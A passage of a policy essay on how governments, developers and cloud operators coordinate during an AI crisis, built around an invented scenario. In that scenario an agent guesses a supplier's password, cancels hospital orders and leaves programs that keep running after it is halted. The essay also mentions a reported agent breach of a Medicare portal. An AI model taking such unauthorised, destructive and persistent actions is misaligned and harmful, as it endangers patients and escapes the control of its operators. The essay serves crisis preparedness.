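A participant can make a provisional commitment when the person who must approve it can't be reached or is waiting for a vote. The commitment should state who has to confirm it, by when, and what both sides will do until then. A developer's representative might say: "We will send the full logs if our general counsel agrees by noon, and we will delete nothing before that." Without a deadline, the other side may start to rely on a promise that nobody has confirmed.

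Some decisions take effect at once but can be withdrawn. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that when Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, he reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic could act on the decision the same day, but its customers could not be sure that it would still hold in a year.

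Engineers and ministers make different decisions, and it is usually better for them to meet separately. The engineers compare logs, find out which copies of the model are still running, and write down what they know and how sure they are. The ministers decide what to tell the public, what to ask of other governments, and on what terms the model may return to service. IAPS proposed something similar for the US-China dialogue. One named person should carry findings and questions between the two groups, so that ministers can ask about a safety measure without anyone mistaking the question for an order to stop it.

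### Seventy-two hours in five countries

The following incident is invented. An American developer sells an agent to a medical supplies company, which runs it on rented servers in Sweden to keep hospitals from running out of stock. On Friday afternoon a pharmacist in Kraków sees that her hospital's order for anaesthetic has been cancelled, although nobody there cancelled it. The agent has guessed a supplier's password and is rewriting orders. Hospitals in Kenya and Uruguay report the same problem. At 8 p.m. Polish time the supplies company traces the account and calls the developer, and the timeline for this example starts with that call. No patient has been harmed, but Monday's operations depend on the weekend's deliveries.

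| Useful by | Decision | Who can make it | Adviser, or to be informed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Halt the agent for this customer | Developer's duty engineer, authorised in advance | Supplies company | The company closes its own account |
| Hour 1 | Disconnect the ordering systems | Each hospital's director | Developer's engineers; health ministry | Block the one supplier account |
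| Hour 3 | Warn other hospitals and governments | Each government's duty officer | AI institutes | The developer writes to hospitals directly |
| As soon as possible | Contain the agent everywhere | Developer, cloud operator and Kenya's health ministry, one step each | Swedish and US governments | A Swedish legal order against the servers |
| Hour 24 | Share the logs | Developer, within privacy law | Hospitals; an AI institute | The institute reads them at the developer's office |
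| Hour 24 | Tell the public | Each government, for its own country | Developer | An hour's warning before any announcement |
| Hour 60 | Restart the model | Developer, unless an authority with power over it forbids this | The three affected governments | Only partial ones |

**Halting and disconnecting.** The engineer halts the agent within minutes. She can't tell the hospitals whether to disconnect, because she doesn't know which patients depend on which deliveries. Kraków switches to ordering by telephone. In Uruguay, nobody on duty knows the paper forms, so the director falls back on blocking the supplier's account.

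**Warning others.** Poland's duty officer is already authorised to pass on unconfirmed reports. At 9 p.m. he sends a notice that separates known facts from guesses and gives the time of the next message. The notice does not commit Poland to anything. The developer also chooses to call the US government.

Containing the agent everywhere takes more than halting it for one customer, because it left small programs on the Swedish servers that go on changing orders without it, and other customers' copies may have done the same. It takes three steps, and each needs an approval. The developer's vice-president needs 4 hours to approve stopping the model for all customers. The cloud operator's lawyers need 12 hours to approve suspending the servers. Kenya's health ministry needs 6 hours to approve cutting the network through which its public hospitals order drugs.

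| How the approvals are sought | Calculation | Last approval arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4 + 12 + 6 | Hour 22 |
| All at once | The longest of 4, 12 and 6 | Hour 12 |
| All at once, with the cloud operator authorised in advance | The longer of 4 and 6 | Hour 6 |
| All three authorised in advance | No approval to wait for | As soon as staff have checked the facts |

Asking everyone at once saves ten hours and needs no new law or contract. If the Kenyan ministry refuses, the others also learn this at hour 6 instead of hour 22. But the saving depends on the approvals being independent. If the cloud operator's lawyers won't start until the vice-president has decided, the last approval arrives at hour 16.

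When approvals run in parallel, the slowest one determines the total time. Authorising the vice-president's step in advance would leave the total at 12 hours, while authorising the cloud operator's step in advance would halve it. The operator's lawyers would still need 12 hours, but they could do the work before an incident, by writing into the contract when the operator may suspend a customer.

**Sharing the logs.** The logs contain names of Polish patients. The developer's representative sends each hospital the part about its own systems and gives everyone the times, addresses and methods. He promises the rest subject to the general counsel's approval by noon on Saturday. The EU's AI Office may be able to demand documents, which would help Poland and Sweden. Kenya and Uruguay have no such power, so they gain most from the fallback, in which an AI institute reads the logs and reports what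 it finds.

Poland wants to tell the public about the incident on Saturday morning, and Uruguay wants to wait. Neither can bind the other, but they can agree to use the same list of facts and to give each other an hour's warning before announcing anything. They can leave the question of blame until after the 72 hours, provided everyone agrees in writing that sharing facts is not an admission of fault.

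**Restarting.** At hour 60 the developer reports that it has repaired the agent and wants it running again for its other customers. Uruguay objects because it has seen no tests. Under the method, the decision clearly belongs to the developer, which can restart the model unless somebody with power over it says no. Washington might be able to, and the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk. Uruguay can keep the agent out of its own hospitals by law, but it cannot stop the model from running in Sweden, which is where the agent got in from the first time.

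A better seat at the talks for Uruguay's minister would not change this, because her government can't delegate a power it doesn't have. The developer may promise to wait for an independent test and may keep that promise. In June Washington set its own conditions for the return of Anthropic's models, and it could choose to add Uruguay's conditions to a similar list. Uruguay would need a treaty or contract made before the incident to have a right to be heard.

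### A crisis role for AI institutes

An AI safety or security institute would probably run the independent test. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. They also want allied countries' institutes to host joint rapid-response teams.

The June order is the best argument for giving the institutes a formal role in a crisis. Britain's institute had already helped to test the safeguards in dispute, and the American institute later found them very strong, according to Anthropic. With a formal role, the American institute could have done that check before the order. The Medicare case is less encouraging, since Australia's institute heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and a crisis mandate only helps if someone tells the institute about the incident.

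Wilkinson and colleagues draw on interviews and three past crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that governments respond best where institutions and expertise already exist, where the harm falls on all major powers and where authority is concentrated. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. None of the crises involved an AI institute, and the study is more about which rules survive a crisis than about who should join the calls on the first night.

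The Future Society's experts raised a more practical objection. Companies voluntarily let AI institutes see models before release, and may stop doing so if the institutes can punish them. They preferred to leave enforcement to regulators and formally link the regulators with the institutes. In the hospital incident, the institute would test the repair and a regulator would decide whether to forbid the restart.

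### Criteria for calling other governments

A convener also has to know when an incident deserves an international call. In a flowchart from Arcadia Impact, a London-based AI governance programme, Gomez and colleagues set out eight criteria for deciding this. The first steps are to check whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is in scope, and whether it is on a short list of events that always require a notice. The remaining steps are to group incidents with a common root cause, rate the harm on a five-level scale, and check for spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

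The grouping would help in the hospital case, because three small disturbances in three countries would count as one incident. The rating might not help, because under the published rules a cross-border incident below level 4 tends to get an "alert", which means sharing information. Full coordination requires severe harm, and no patient has suffered severe harm at hour 2. Loss of control over the agent would require immediate escalation, but two duty officers could easily disagree about whether the developer has lost control, since the engineer can still switch the agent off.

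Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria by assessing ten incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. The test exposed a weakness in their scale. Neither the mass production of sexual deepfakes nor psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any category, though regulators treated both as severe.

Someone also has to supply the facts needed to apply the criteria. The developer usually sees the danger first but has the least incentive to report it. OpenAI kept the Medicare breach to itself for 29 days, and a flowchart would not have shortened that delay. Developers can't see some incidents at all. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point to state influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light through intelligence services and journalists. A participant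 list limited to those who run the model would leave out both groups.

### Plans on file

Mengesha's proposed registry of crisis plans comes closest to the method above. Each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act and what resources it had set aside, and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

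Such a filing might have changed the Lehman weekend. If Barclays had put on record that any open-ended guarantee needed a shareholder vote, the New York Fed would have had no reason to be stunned on the Sunday. In the hospital incident, the filings would let participants know about the cloud operator's 12-hour wait in advance. A filing is only a statement of intent, however, and the duty engineer would still need her employer's authorisation.

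The argument is conceptual, and nobody has tried the registry. Mengesha cites experiments in which players stopped cooperating to prevent a climate disaster once they were unsure where the danger point lay. This is indirect support at best, because participants would learn about one another's plans from a registry, not where the danger begins. Mengesha also expects some organisations to file plans they can't or won't carry out, and others to mistake a filed plan for preparation. TEPCO's plan put the superintendent in charge, but its head office overrode him.

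### A lead body for each type of crisis

In the August 2026 pilot study *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues examine what a government must be able to do in any kind of AI crisis. They set out 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios, which cover cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and the concentration of power. They advise naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now and checking which laboratories, vendors and foreign regulators it could call on.

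Their ratings put mobilising institutions and joint international action at or near the top under almost every possible government strategy. But when they counted only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination is useful nearly everywhere, but on these ratings it rarely decides the outcome, so a lead body that could convene everyone but had no power to stop anything would be weak.

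These numbers are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. The method also doesn't specify when a government should act.

The advice is easy to follow, and the Fukushima response supports it. Soldiers, police and firefighters sprayed water on the plant for three days before Kan put one of them in charge. But the type of crisis may be unclear at first. Services Australia took OpenAI's email to be about an ordinary software weakness, and in Kraków the cancelled order could be a clerical error, a criminal attack or a runaway agent. So a government also needs a default lead to handle the case until its type is established. According to the pilot, cutting off computing power is easier in the country where the machines are, so the lead in Poland would need a counterpart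 in Sweden.

### Small groups or wide ones

When everyone has to agree, a small group is more likely to decide in time. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of getting an answer from home within two hours, independently of the others. A group of five then has a 59 per cent chance of getting every answer in time, and a group of twenty has a 12 per cent chance. A small group can also discuss an unrepaired weakness with less risk of a leak. Wilkinson and colleagues consider forums that work by consensus too slow for an emergency, and would begin with allies that already share intelligence. Mengesha would start with single countries, pairs of countries or single industries, as long as their procedures are compatible enough to join up later.

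But small groups can leave out people who then have to deal with the consequences, such as the Korean defenders who lost Mythos, or the Asian supervisors whose markets opened first after the Credit Suisse merger. They can also leave out somebody whose consent they need. The Americans settled most of the Lehman rescue among themselves, then found that they needed London's consent. A group of the United States and its closest allies might not include Kenya, whose ministry controls one of the three steps to containment. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves point out that middle powers can offer neutral meeting places and control bottlenecks in supply chains, and that poorer countries may suffer most when others decide without them.

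Much of this conflict goes away if participants are chosen separately for each decision. Twenty governments can receive a warning as quickly as five, because nobody waits for their approval. The containment call in the hospital incident needs only three people with the authority to approve containment, plus their advisers. The conflict remains for the restart, because very few of the many countries with a stake in it have a vote.

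### Senior people or technical ones

Ministers and chief executives can change their organization's answer during the call and overrule a department that refuses to help. Only Kan could have put the government and TEPCO in the same building. An engineer can't offer a hospital compensation.

Senior leaders often lack the facts. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister without raising the Medicare breach, and officials only understood what the agent had done after a technical briefing. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on the day of that briefing, 12 days after the email, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Two engineers could have discussed those details on the first morning.

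High rank can also cause problems. Kan's questions about seawater were reasonable, but because a prime minister was asking them, TEPCO's managers tried to stop the pumps. The most senior person isn't always the best negotiator, either. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown took over the talks with the US government from Dario Amodei. The talks succeeded, though Anthropic's new filter may have contributed more than the change of negotiator.

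Technical staff have the opposite weakness, since they may agree on exactly what should happen but have no power to order it. Written authority can fix that for decisions that somebody foresaw. The developer's engineer, the cloud operator's night manager and the hospitals' pharmacists can then staff the hospital call in shifts for all 72 hours, and the ministers can join at fixed times to answer a written yes-or-no question.
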